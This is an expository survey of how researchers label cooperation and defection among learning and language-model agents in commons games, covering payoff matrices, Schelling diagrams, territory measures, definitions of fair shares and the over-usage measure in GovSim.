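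Long took cooperative policies from agents that could also vote to submit to a common authority, and defecting policies from ordinary learners. In one run the payoffs per step were $R=0.459$, $P=0.455$, $T=0.446$ and $S=0.426$, which make the game a Stag Hunt. But mutual cooperation beat mutual defection by less than 1%, and with gaps this small, the type of dilemma can easily depend on the run. Across 15 runs, only about two-thirds of the matrices were Stag Hunts.

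Learned policies have also been sorted by restraint. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) studied four controllers that draw water from a shared tank by opening and closing valves. They scored each policy by the percentage of time the agent kept its valve closed, and classified policies below 25% as defecting and those above 35% as cooperative.

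Varying how fast the tank refilled during training produced the two sets. Agents generally learned more restraint when water was scarce, so scarcity produced the cooperators and abundance the defectors. In Gathering, scarcity produced the defectors instead, because policies there were scored on shooting rivals rather than on saving water, and scarcity gives agents a reason to do both.

These labels fit only loosely. With all four valves open, the agents draw 0.1 units of water per step. At the fastest refill rate used in training, 0.1 units also flow in each step, so an agent that never closes its valve takes nothing from anyone, yet it counts as a defector. The test games used a refill rate of 0.055, a starting stock of 0.5 and 100 steps. Four agents that each closed their valves 36% of the time would all count as cooperators, but they would draw 0.064 units per step and empty the tank after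 about 56 steps. To make the water last all 100 steps, they would each have to close their valves 40% of the time.

A closed valve at least appears in the record at every step, unlike an apple that an agent chose to leave.

### Labels that pass the test and are still wrong

Researchers choose the policy sets before they fill in the matrix, so the matrix can be used to test whether the labels produce a dilemma, but not whether the labels are right. In Gathering, the training conditions determined which policies went into which set. The resulting Prisoner's Dilemmas are good evidence of how the payoffs of the peaceful and aggressive policies compare, but they don't show that cooperating in Gathering means being peaceful.

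The test does reject some bad labels. Suppose that in the two-patch orchard, "defecting" means raiding the other patch in round 10, when the raid does no harm. If both agents do this, each gets 22 apples instead of 20. Mutual defection then yields more than mutual cooperation, so the labels fail the test's first inequality.

Suppose instead that the cooperators are slow agents that can pick only 2 apples a round, always at their own patch, and the defectors are fast agents that pick as many as they can from both patches. Two slow agents get 20 apples each, and two fast agents get 4 each. When a fast agent is paired with a slow one, the fast agent gets 22 and the slow one gets 2. These payoffs are the same as those for keeping and raiding, so they satisfy every inequality, even though the slow "cooperator" would strip both patches if it could. Payoffs depend only on what agents do, so no test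 based on payoffs can distinguish the two cases.

The result also depends on how the policies were trained. Pretorius and colleagues used policies from seven learning algorithms, most of which let the agents share information. They also gave each agent a small share of its neighbours' rewards. By their test, the same water system was a dilemma with the policies from six of the algorithms but not with the policies from the seventh. They therefore call a sequential social dilemma "an environment and policy dependent phenomenon".

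### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

A payoff matrix soon becomes unmanageable in larger groups. With twelve agents and two kinds of policy, there are $2^{12} = 4096$ combinations. A Schelling diagram reduces these to two curves by assuming that only the number of cooperators matters, not which agents they are. One curve, $C(x)$, gives the average payoff of a cooperator when $x$ of the other agents cooperate, and the other, $D(x)$, gives the average payoff of a defector in the same position. For twelve agents, the two curves have only 24 values in total.

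Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used these curves to extend the definition of a sequential social dilemma to $N$ agents. In terms of $C$ and $D$, the conditions are

$$C(N-1) > D(0), \qquad C(N-1) > C(0),$$

together with fear, meaning $D(x) > C(x)$ when few others cooperate, or greed, meaning $D(x) > C(x)$ when many do. With two agents, $C(1)$, $C(0)$, $D(1)$ and $D(0)$ are simply $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$. Hughes and colleagues count all the cooperators instead of the other cooperators, so their version of the second inequality refers to the payoff of cooperators in a group that has none. Counting the others avoids this.

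One of the worlds Hughes and colleagues used was Harvest, an orchard for five agents. At each step, an apple regrows on an empty spot with a probability that depends on how many apples are within two tiles: 0.05 for three or more, 0.02 for two, 0.005 for one and 0 for none. To get cooperators, they changed the world so that some agents couldn't pick apples where few were left. The others, who could pick anywhere, served as defectors. The resulting diagram met the conditions for a dilemma.

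This comes closer than beam counts to a label for agents that only move and collect, because it concerns which apples an agent picks. Unrestricted agents could be scored on, for example, the share of their apples that they take from sparse areas. Researchers would still have to choose how sparse is too sparse, and the score would count picking the last apples just before the episode ends, even though nothing could regrow in time. The cooperators in the diagram were also forced to hold back, so it shows what would happen if agents did so but doesn't show whether any agent would learn to.

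Perolat and colleagues, who had introduced these diagrams for learned policies a year earlier, gave the two groups neutral names, L and R. In one diagram, L agents used the tagging beam and R agents didn't. Late in training, taggers earned more whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the average payoff was highest when seven agents didn't tag and the rest did, which makes it hard to call tagging simply defection. Perolat and colleagues also drew diagrams for fast and slow agents, for large and small networks, and for agents that discounted the future more or less. Researchers can draw such a diagram for any two kinds of agent, so they need a separate reason to call one kind cooperative.

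### Four scores for the group

Perolat and colleagues also proposed four scores for describing a group without sorting its members. Let $R^i$ be agent $i$'s total reward over an episode of $T$ steps, and $t^i$ the average step at which it receives a reward. Leaving out the averaging over episodes, the scores are:

$$\text{Efficiency: } U = \frac{\sum_i R^i}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{Equality: } E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

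$$\text{Sustainability: } S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i \qquad\qquad \text{Peace: } P = N - \frac{\text{total steps agents spend in time-out}}{T}$$

Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when all agents earn the same. Sustainability is high when agents are still finding apples late in the episode, and peace, written $P$, is the average number of agents in play. Hughes and colleagues keep the first three measures but use $P$ for the amount of waste that agents clean up in another of their worlds.

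The table gives the scores for four ways of playing the two-patch orchard, with a round as one step.

| Behaviour | Apples for A and B | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps to its own patch | 20 and 20 | 4.0 | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| A raids in round 1 | 22 and 2 | 2.4 | 0.58 | 3.25 | 2 |
| A raids in round 10 | 22 and 20 | 4.2 | 0.98 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Both take all they can | 4 and 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

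Without a beam, agents cannot remove each other, so the peace score is always 2 and carries no information. Equality is perfect whether the agents keep the orchard alive or ruin it together. Efficiency and sustainability distinguish those two cases well.

None of the four scores can label an individual agent as a cooperator or defector. If B raided and A lost its patch instead, all four would stay the same, because each formula treats the agents alike. Splitting a score into individual parts doesn't help much either. If sustainability were calculated for each agent, it would be higher for the raider than for its victim. A raids in round 1 and collects in all ten rounds, so its average collection time is 5.5, while B collects only in round 1, so its average is 1.

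### How recent suites check their worlds

Newer collections of test worlds still use Schelling diagrams but obtain the two sets of policies differently. In SocialJax, a suite of nine worlds, Guo and colleagues took cooperators from agents trained on the group's total reward and defectors from agents trained on their own reward, then averaged the payoffs over 30 episodes. This avoids choosing a behaviour score, but it assumes that agents trained on the group's total reward have learned to serve the group. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning world, these agents reached a return of 970, while agents that gave the others' rewards half the weight of their own reached 1,780. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent can do well without contributing and can't easily tell which of its actions helped, so the "cooperators" in the diagram may fall well short of the best possible cooperation.

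Diagrams for similar orchards can also show different incentives. In SocialJax's open orchard, an agent does better to cooperate if all the others do, so the dilemma involves fear but not greed. Willis and colleagues found that an agent in Commons Harvest always gained by switching to the selfish policy. The layouts and training differed, so both results may be correct, but calling Harvest a dilemma doesn't specify which kind. In SocialJax's two-room orchard, a single defector did much less damage than in the open one, because after stripping one room it had to find its way into the other.

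*Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies worlds where agents differ, for instance because some earn more per apple. It draws a separate curve for each type of agent, because a single average could hide that only some types gain by defecting. In Coins, where each coin matches one player's colour, its cooperators can't pick up coins of the wrong colour. As in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest, the researchers made agents cooperators by imposing a restriction on them.

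*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) adds a check for a negative relation between an individual's contribution and its own payoff, and a positive relation between the group's contributions and the group's payoff. The check doesn't require two sets of policies and uses the whole range of behaviour, including the middle that thresholds leave out, but someone still has to decide what counts as a contribution.

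SocialJax also scores the agents' behaviour, using a separate measure for each kind of world. In Coins, players only move and collect. A player gets 1 for taking any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour reduces the other player's reward by 2. The cooperation score is the number of coins that agents collect in their own colour. Agents trained on their own reward scored 101, against 164 for agents trained on the total, but the gap in their returns was much wider, at 39 against 164. Half of all coins are an agent's own colour, so an agent that takes coins of either colour still collects many of its own. The share of an agent's coins that match its colour would be a better measure of cooperation than the count.

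For the orchards, the score is the number of apples left on the map. In the open orchard, selfish agents left about 1 apple and agents trained on the group total left about 24. Agents trained with an altruistic bonus, which lost reward when they earned much relative to the others, left the most, about 38. But their return was about 255, compared with 420 for agents trained on the group total. Guo and colleagues note that altruistic agents may leave apples for others that nobody picks, and that in extreme cases a group can keep the score high by collecting nothing.

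The same ambiguity affects a score in the later suite OpenSocialJax, where Guo and colleagues measure how widely a team shares the work of cleaning a river. If agent $i$ does a share $s_i$ of the cleaning, the effective number of cleaners is $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, which is 5 when five agents clean equally and 1 when one agent does all the cleaning. This number fell over repeated trials for nearly every language model they tested, which could mean either free-riding or a sensible division of labour. To distinguish the two, they also measured the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning almost as much and their returns held up, which fits specialisation, while teams of GPT-6-Sol cleaned less and earned less, which fits free-riding.

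## Is dividing the ground into territories a form of cooperation?

Unlike the four group scores, a record of where each agent collects can distinguish one agent from another. If two agents settle in different parts of an orchard and both parts stay productive, the agents may appear to be cooperating by sharing the land. Some researchers design their tests on the assumption that this kind of division is cooperative. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) includes a scripted kitchen partner, the Territory agent, which works mostly on its own side of the room. The documentation lists its normal mode as standard cooperative behaviour, while a variant that works on its partner's side is called Invader.

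Here, a territory is a region where one agent does nearly all the collecting, whether or not it can keep others out. Some models use a narrower definition. In *Accelerating Network-Agent Dispersion* (2026), an agent that owns a point on a network stays there, and any other agent that arrives must leave at the next step. Agents that can only move and collect cannot force one another to leave.

### Why a sole harvester has reason to hold back

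The main argument for territories, which comes from economics, is that an agent with a resource to itself bears the whole loss from overusing it, so it has a reason to leave enough to regrow. Suppose that in the two-patch orchard an agent could take all 4 apples from a patch in one round, instead of at most 2. If A is alone in its patch and takes all 4 in round 1, it gains 2 apples immediately but loses 2 in each of the nine later rounds, 18 in total. If A and B share the patch and normally take 1 apple each per round, A still gains 2 by taking the rest, but it loses only 9 apples, and B loses the other 9. With ten agents sharing the patch, A would lose only 1.8 apples, less than the 2 it gained.

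An agent that shares a patch can't count on finding the apples it left. If it has its own territory, the apples it leaves are still there in the next round, and it can manage them without communicating with the other agents or knowing what they have taken.

Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a map so small that an agent moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The trained agent learned a sustainable policy that was close to optimal.

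Territories can also keep an orchard alive when nobody holds back. Under the original rules of the two-patch orchard, an agent can take only 2 apples a round from a patch, so an agent alone in its patch can't destroy it, however greedy it is. Perolat and colleagues similarly designed their large map so that a single agent can't strip it but several harvesting together easily can. In worlds like these, a divided orchard staying healthy is not evidence of restraint.

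### Territories among people

Much of the interest in territories comes from research on how people manage shared resources. Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, had groups harvest a regrowing resource on a screen over three rounds, with everyone free to harvest anywhere. Groups that couldn't communicate used up the resource quickly every time. When participants could talk face to face, they informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly. Participants who had used private plots in an earlier experiment made effective rules sooner, largely by copying those plots. Participants without that experience needed an extra round to do as well, but invented a wider variety of rules.

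Perolat and colleagues cite this study as a case of territories emerging spontaneously. The participants created the territories by talking to each other, so "spontaneously" is accurate only in the sense that nobody imposed them.

In a related experiment, described in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) studied 33 groups of five students who couldn't talk but could have territories backed by fines. Each group harvested tokens worth one cent each from a grid of 20 by 50 cells, where empty cells refilled faster if more of their neighbours held tokens. In the first round, every group stripped the grid, after 82 seconds on average, and then had to watch an empty screen for another two and a half to three minutes.

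In the second round, some groups used a grid divided into five private plots. The researchers imposed the plots on nine groups and let another twenty vote on whether to have them. Voting for plots cost a participant 50 tokens, and a group got them if at least three members paid. Nine of the twenty groups did. Participants could still enter one another's plots, but each token they took there carried a 10% chance of a fine. The fine was 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that.

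| Groups in round 2 | Tokens per person | Seconds until the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for plots | 278 | 290 |
| Had plots imposed | 289 | 319 |
| Voted against plots | 178 | 86 |

The fines were too weak to explain all of this. Until a participant's first fine, stealing a token cost half a token on average, so stealing was still profitable. Yet participants stole only about 16 tokens on average, and 30% stole none. Only a few participants kept their own plots near the most productive level, so having a plot to oneself didn't guarantee good management.

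The third round had no plots, and many groups stripped the grid as fast as they had in round 1. Groups that had chosen plots lasted 138 seconds on average, compared with 81 in round 1. They had learned something from the plots, but not enough to keep the resource from running out without them.

People also keep to a division less when they can see less of one another. In *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, Janssen (2013) ran a similar experiment with 23 groups of five who could exchange text messages in half of the periods. Groups commonly agreed to divide the grid into four corners and a middle. Groups whose members could see only six cells in each direction made the same kinds of agreement but kept to them less, and their members were more willing to take isolated tokens when nobody else was in view. Each additional period with messages raised the harvest by about 52 tokens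 in groups with a full view, but by only about 20 in groups with a limited one.

The best-known territories outside the laboratory are probably those of Maine's lobster fishers. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (Waring and Acheson, 2017) describes groups called harbor gangs, usually of 8 to 50 boats, that hold unofficial fishing areas. The law requires only a state licence to set traps, but a newcomer also needs the gang's acceptance. Gangs warn intruders and then damage or destroy their traps, which is illegal and often leads to retaliation. Some gangs defend the area near their harbour strongly and more distant waters less so. Others, mostly on islands, defend a sharp boundary around their whole area.

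Because many boats share each area, the conflict over how much to fish continues inside it. From the 1950s, most gangs suffered from members setting more and more traps to keep up with one another. In the 1970s, four island gangs set their own limits on traps. All four already defended a sharp boundary, and Waring and Acheson attribute the gangs' success to close communities with stable membership. A territory made it easier for members to benefit from restraint, but they still had to agree on limits.

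### What twelve learning agents did

Perolat and colleagues studied a similar problem with agents that could neither talk nor fine one another. They placed twelve independent learners in a regrowing orchard for episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent saw 20 tiles ahead and 10 to either side. The chance that an apple would regrow on an empty spot depended on how many apples remained within two tiles:

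| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.10 |

A spot with five apples nearby took 10 steps on average to regrow an apple, while a spot with only one nearby took 100. Agents could also use a tagging beam to remove a rival for 25 steps.

Training went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues call the first one naïvety, and it lasted about 900 episodes. The agents moved at random at first and gradually learned to head for dense groups of apples. They found no use for the beam and mostly stopped firing it. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode.

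In the tragedy phase that followed, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through an episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity, agents learned to tag rivals, at first when apples were very scarce and later even when there were more. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to some agents being in time-out at any moment, which left fewer eating. When they disabled the tagging beam, sustainability ended considerably lower.

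This recovery doesn't require territories, since tagging reduces the pressure on the apples wherever it happens. To see whether an agent would hold a territory, the researchers gave the beam to only one of the twelve. This agent learned to keep the others out of part of the map and harvest there sustainably. It moved over a smaller area than the other eleven and collected more apples. The others generally exhausted the rest of the map.

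The researchers then gave every agent a beam again and compared maps where each region had one entrance, maps with extra entrances and maps with no inner walls. Rewards were most unequal where regions had a single entrance, because an agent could guard such a region more easily. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up when all four regions were equally productive, but never did when one region was richer.

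### Holding ground without force

The clearest learned territories in these experiments depended on force, which is unavailable to agents that can only move and collect. Such an agent can leave apples to regrow, but it can't stop a rival from eating them. Leaving more apples may even attract rivals. In the experiment with private plots, Janssen and colleagues found that participants stole more when their neighbour's plot held more tokens than their own. Most thefts happened just across the border, and there was no sign that they were retaliatory.

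An undefended territory can still last if other agents gain nothing overall by crossing into it. In the two-patch orchard, A gains 2 apples by raiding B's patch in round 1 because it can also harvest at home in the same round. If the walk took so long that A missed its harvest at home, A would take 2 apples from B but lose 2 of its own, so it would have no reason to go.

A pair that stays apart leaves the same record in both versions. But Turner's definition of cooperation requires an opportunity to defect, so the pair cooperates only in the version where an agent would gain by raiding the other's territory. If B enforces the boundary by shooting every intruder, A gains nothing by crossing, so A isn't cooperating by staying home.

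In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, agents divide the land without using force, although they have a beam available. A language model, instead of a learning algorithm, wrote the policy as a computer program and revised it after seeing the results. Ten agents ran the same program in Gathering. The best programs assigned each apple to the nearest agent and never fired the beam. The best configuration had an efficiency of 4.59 apples per step, close to the maximum that this orchard can produce, and an equality of 0.97. When every agent instead walked to the apple nearest to it, efficiency was 1.29 and equality was 0.54.

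The gain is large, but it came from agents not chasing the same apples. Apples in Gathering regrow on a timer, so no agent had to leave apples unpicked for the future. Unlike independent learners, these agents also ran programs that could read the positions of all agents and apples, and they could rely on each other to run the same code.

Agents can also learn to preserve a shared resource without dividing it. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models that shared a team reward. In Commons Harvest, apple patches survived much better after training because some agents learned to wait, although the team's reward hardly changed. In Clean Up, the agents did divide the world by place; some cleaned the river while others ate in the orchard. Under a criterion based only on territories, the Clean Up agents would count as cooperative,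 but the Commons Harvest agents would not.

In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), agents learn to gather instead of spreading out. Each agent can see other agents and whether they have recently found food, but can't see the food itself, so it makes sense to follow successful neighbours. Self-interested learning can therefore lead as naturally to sharing ground as to dividing it.

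### Three ways to measure a territory

Perolat and colleagues measured the size of an agent's range by the variance of its position. If agent $i$ stands at $x_t$ at step $t$ and its average position is $\bar{x}$, this is

$$\text{range size}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2 .$$

A small range isn't necessarily a territory, since two agents can both stay in the same corner. A large variance in position also doesn't mean that an agent uses much ground. An agent that divides its time equally between two tiles 10 steps apart has a variance of 25, while one that spends equal time on all 11 tiles along the same line has a variance of 10.

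Range overlap compares two agents directly. Divide the map into cells, and let $p_A(c)$ and $p_B(c)$ be the shares of their time that A and B spend in cell $c$. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each cell:

$$O(A,B) = \sum_{c} \min\bigl(p_A(c),\, p_B(c)\bigr).$$

If A spends 80% of its time in the left patch and 20% in the right, and B spends 30% and 70%, the overlap is $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$.

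The measured overlap depends on the size of the cells and the length of the record. It is always 1 if a single cell covers the whole map, and it can be low by chance if the cells are small and the episodes short. Suppose two agents each land on one of 100 cells uniformly at random at every step. Their overlap will average about 0.48 after 100 steps and about 0.94 after 10,000. An overlap of 0.48 is therefore hard to interpret unless a study also reports what agents without territories would score over the same number of steps.

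A third measure is the share of an agent's pickups made inside its own region. This requires a rule for assigning regions to agents. Assigning each region to the agent that collects the most there gives almost every agent a home region, including agents that roam over most of the map.

It also matters whether the share describes the agent or the region. Suppose the left patch of the two-patch orchard belongs to A and the right patch to B. The table compares four ways of playing, with one cell per patch. In the second row, A divides its time equally between the patches during the raid, and in the last row, both agents do so throughout.

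| Behaviour | Range overlap | Share of A's pickups made in the left patch | Share of the right patch's apples picked by B | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps to its own patch | 0 | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| A raids in round 1 | 0.05 | 91% | 50% | 24 |
| They swap patches every round | 1 | 50% | 50% | 40 |
| Both take all they can | 1 | 50% | 50% | 8 |

After the raid, overlap is almost zero and A has made 20 of its 22 pickups at home. By both measures A appears to respect B's territory, even though it has destroyed B's patch. The share of the right patch's apples picked by B falls to one half, which does show the raid. But none of the three measures distinguishes the agents that swap patches from those that ruin the orchard.

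In Melting Pot's Territory worlds, agents can claim resources, and a claimed resource then gives its owner reward over time, so researchers don't have to infer who owns what. But agents there can also zap one another and destroy resources, so the results don't show what agents would do if they could only move and collect.

### Low overlap with no social cause

Two agents can stay apart without taking each other into account. For example, they might always start in separate rooms joined by a long corridor, with enough apples in each room for one agent. Each agent may learn to collect apples in its own room and never explore the other. The overlap between their territories would then be zero, but each agent might stay in its room even if the other agent were absent.

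Starting points can create apparent territories even in an open field. An agent that always begins in the north and finds apples nearby has little reason to walk south, especially when discounting makes distant apples worth less. If researchers randomise the starting points, the apparent territories may disappear, or an agent may settle wherever it starts.

Short sight adds to the effect because an agent can't head for apples it can't see. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a world called Pac-Men in which four agents start where four corridors meet, with food at the far ends. Each agent sees only whether there is food in a three-by-three grid around it, so it can't see the other agents, and there are no collisions. If each agent takes a different corridor, they will hardly overlap outside the starting area, but this can't be because one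 noticed another and made way for it.

The agents in Pac-Men could have learned to separate because of one another during training, even if they don't respond to one another during an episode. They share a team reward, and each piece of food can be eaten only once, so training favours taking different corridors. Low overlap alone can't distinguish this from mere habit, so further tests are needed, such as removing the other agent.

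The people in Janssen's experiment had already agreed how to divide the ground, and a limited view made it easier to break that agreement unnoticed. In learning agents that have made none, a limited view can have almost the opposite effect, producing behavior that looks like a well-kept agreement.

### When keeping others out is the defection

One agent can also use a territory to exploit the rest. Suppose A can keep B out of both patches without losing any reward. A takes 2 apples from each patch every round and finishes with 40, while B gets none. The orchard stays healthy, and one agent does all the collecting in each region. The group total is 40, the same as when A and B had a patch each. With equal weights, A hasn't defected by Turner's definition, though few people would call this cooperation.

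If A loses one apple per round by guarding the orchard, it finishes with 30. That is still 10 more than it would have with one patch, but the group total has fallen by 10, so A has now defected. Tagging in Perolat and colleagues' orchard similarly reduces collecting time.

Even so, it isn't clear that the single tagger in the experiment defected. If everyone would otherwise have stripped the map, protecting part of it may have increased the group's harvest. The tagger would look much worse if the alternative were twelve agents that all held back.

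Agents without a beam have fewer ways to exclude others, but they can still block a corridor. The blocker loses most of its own collecting time unless apples grow within reach of the entrance. Overlap can be low because an agent leaves its neighbour's patch alone or because it stands in the entrance to its own, so researchers need to check which agents are preventing others from collecting.

### Taking turns instead of dividing the ground

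People who share a resource can also divide it by time. Janssen describes irrigation systems in which each farmer has a set time to draw water, depending on the farm's position and size. In some Alpine commons, villagers cut an agreed number of trees together on a set date, sort the timber into roughly equal stacks and assign them at random.

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, studied whether learning agents could develop such conventions. Up to 64 agents fished from one stock, and each chose only how much effort to put in. They couldn't move, so they couldn't form territories. The catch from a given effort rises in proportion to the stock, up to a limit, and the stock regrows from the remaining fish. Leaving the fish alone for a while therefore increases the later catch.

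Each agent knew only its own past efforts and rewards, which made turn-taking difficult. Danassis and colleagues then showed all the agents the same repeating sequence of numbers, unrelated to the fish. An agent could learn to fish hard at one number and rest at another. The agents learned to take turns and to leave fallow periods in which the stock recovered. Their total reward rose by 258% on average, and they could fish sustainably in a wider range of conditions.

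The agents still learned independently, without messages, punishments or shared rewards. Agents in an orchard could use a step counter in the same way, if the designers let them see one. In the two-patch orchard, A could go left in odd rounds and right in even rounds, while B did the opposite. Each patch would lose 2 apples a round and refill, and each agent would finish with 20 apples.

Danassis and colleagues point out that the territories in Perolat and colleagues' work can increase inequality, while their own agents kept fairness high. Suppose the left patch could supply 3 apples a round and the right patch only 1. Over 10 rounds, fixed territories would give A 30 apples and B 10. If the agents swapped patches every round, each would collect 20, and the group total would still be 40. The range overlap would be 0 with fixed territories and 1 with swapping, so a criterion that rewards low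 overlap would rank the fixed territories as more cooperative.

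## What is a fair share, and is taking more than it defection?

When one patch is richer than the other, swapping patches is more cooperative than keeping fixed territories only if the agents owe each other equal harvests. If they do, a simple criterion is that agent $i$ defects when its harvest $R_i$ exceeds its fair share $F_i$. Researchers then have to define a fair share, and the choice of definition can change even which of two agents counts as having taken too much.

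### Four definitions

The simplest definition gives each of $N$ agents an equal part of what the group collected:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j R_j .$$

Researchers can calculate an equal share from the pickups alone, without knowing how apples grow. Equal division appeals to anyone who thinks that agents with no special claim to the apples should get the same amount. People also settle on it easily when they can't talk. The economist Thomas Schelling asked 40 people to imagine dividing 100 dollars with a partner they couldn't communicate with, where both would get nothing if their claims added up to more than 100. Thirty-six of them claimed 50. But this definition, like the half-the-apples rule, doesn't limit how many apples the group takes in total.

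An equal part of what the stock can regrow does limit the group. If $f(t)$ is the most that the group can take at step $t$ without leaving a smaller stock for the next step, each agent's share is

$$F_i(t) = \frac{f(t)}{N} .$$

If defection means taking more than a fair share, researchers need to know the current stock and the regrowth rule to identify it. Someone who judges an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it might defend this definition, because the stock shrinks if every agent takes more than its share.

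Other definitions allow unequal shares. If $Q$ is the amount to divide and $w_i$ is agent $i$'s weight, a proportional share is

$$F_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\, Q .$$

The weight can stand for effort, access or need. People who think work earns a reward would choose effort, and those who respect existing holdings would choose access. All three are hard to measure in a grid world. Steps walked are a possible measure of effort, but a clumsy agent walks further for each apple and would earn a larger share for it. Agents have needs only if the designers build them in. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) does this in a fishery where five language-model agents have to survive on their catch. In its harshest setting the harvest can't support all five, so equal shares could leave all of them short.

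Fair-division theory offers the maximin share. An agent imagines dividing the goods into $N$ bundles and then receiving the worst one. The maximin share is the most it could guarantee itself:

$$F_i = \max_{(B_1,\dots,B_N)} \; \min_k \; v_i(B_k),$$

where $v_i(B_k)$ is the value of bundle $B_k$ to agent $i$. Researchers therefore need to know what every bundle is worth to each agent. The definition is useful for goods that agents can't cut up. Suppose three patches yield 7, 2 and 1 apples a round, and each patch must go to one of two agents. The most even division puts the 7 in one bundle and the other two patches in the other, so the maximin share is 3, although an equal part would be 5. Unlike the other definitions, the maximin share is a minimum that each agent should receive. To turn it into a label, we can say that an agent defects if it takes so much that another agent ends up below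 its maximin share.

The verdicts can differ widely, as a small example shows. An orchard holds 20 apples, and whatever remains after each round doubles, up to a limit of 20, so the group can take 10 apples each round without shrinking the stock. Agent A takes 7 after walking 14 steps, and agent B takes 5 after walking 6.

| Definition | A's share | B's share | Who took too much? |
|---|---|---|---|
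| Equal part of the harvest | 6 | 6 | A |
| Equal part of the regrowth | 5 | 5 | A |
| Regrowth in proportion to steps walked | 7 | 3 | B |
| Maximin share of the regrowth | 5 | 5 | Neither, since both got at least 5 |

Together they took 2 apples too many, and the stock falls to 16. The definitions differ over who is responsible for this.

How a group divides its resources also affects how its members behave later. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated agents that could contribute to pools they shared with their neighbours in a network. Each pool grew, and its members then divided it. When they divided it equally, contributions fell to almost nothing, because agents that gave nothing received as much as the rest. When they divided it in proportion to contributions, about half of the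 agents kept contributing, but the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, reached about 0.65. When a learned planner mixed the two rules, nearly everyone contributed and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. The planner protected agents with few neighbours and redistributed from those with many. In this model, an agent whose resources fall too low can't contribute, so not contributing isn't always a choice.

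### Over-usage in GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) bases a widely used measure on regrowth. In its simulation, GovSim, five language-model agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others caught and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the population collapses. Unlike the gatherers in an orchard, these agents can talk, but the measure uses only the amounts they take.

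If $h(t)$ is the stock and $g$ is its growth multiplier, the most the group can sustainably catch is

$$f(t) = \max\{x : g\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\} .$$

With doubling, this is half the stock. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 for each agent. Over-usage is the percentage of actions that exceed the threshold:

$$o = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \mathbb{1}\bigl(r_i^t > f(t)\bigr)}{N m},$$

where $r_i^t$ is agent $i$'s catch in month $t$, $m$ is the number of months the lake survived, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

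As printed, the formula compares one agent's catch with the limit for all five. If each agent takes 20 tons from a full lake, the lake is empty after a month, but over-usage is zero because nobody took more than 50 tons. Using $f(t)/N$ instead would put all five over the limit, but it can also count a harmless catch as over-usage. If one agent takes 15 tons and the others take 5 each, the lake refills completely, but the agent with 15 is over its limit of 10.

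The published results don't fit either version of the formula. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents used up the whole stock in the first month of every run. At most one of five agents can catch more than half a lake, so the printed formula can't give more than 20%, but the reported figure is 38.7%. The agents' catches were also nearly equal, so most of them must have taken well over 10 tons, and the per-agent version would give much more than 38.7%. Piatti and colleagues may have counted what agents asked for, which could explain the figure because several agents can each ask for more than half the lake.

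None of the 15 models tested kept the resource alive in every run. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53% of its runs, with 11% over-usage. Some of the excess was probably poor reasoning rather than greed, because the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time when asked on their own. In another test, a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents. The equality score fell from 94% to 72%, but over-usage rose only from 11% to 16%. Over-usage measures how often agents exceed the threshold, not by how much, so it isn't very sensitive to one agent that takes a great deal.

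These models are now old, but researchers still use the measure. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the work with newer models and found that stronger models could lead weaker ones in the same group to fish more sustainably. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the over-usage formula, explicitly describes the threshold as a combined harvest, and gives over-usage a quarter of the weight in an overall score.

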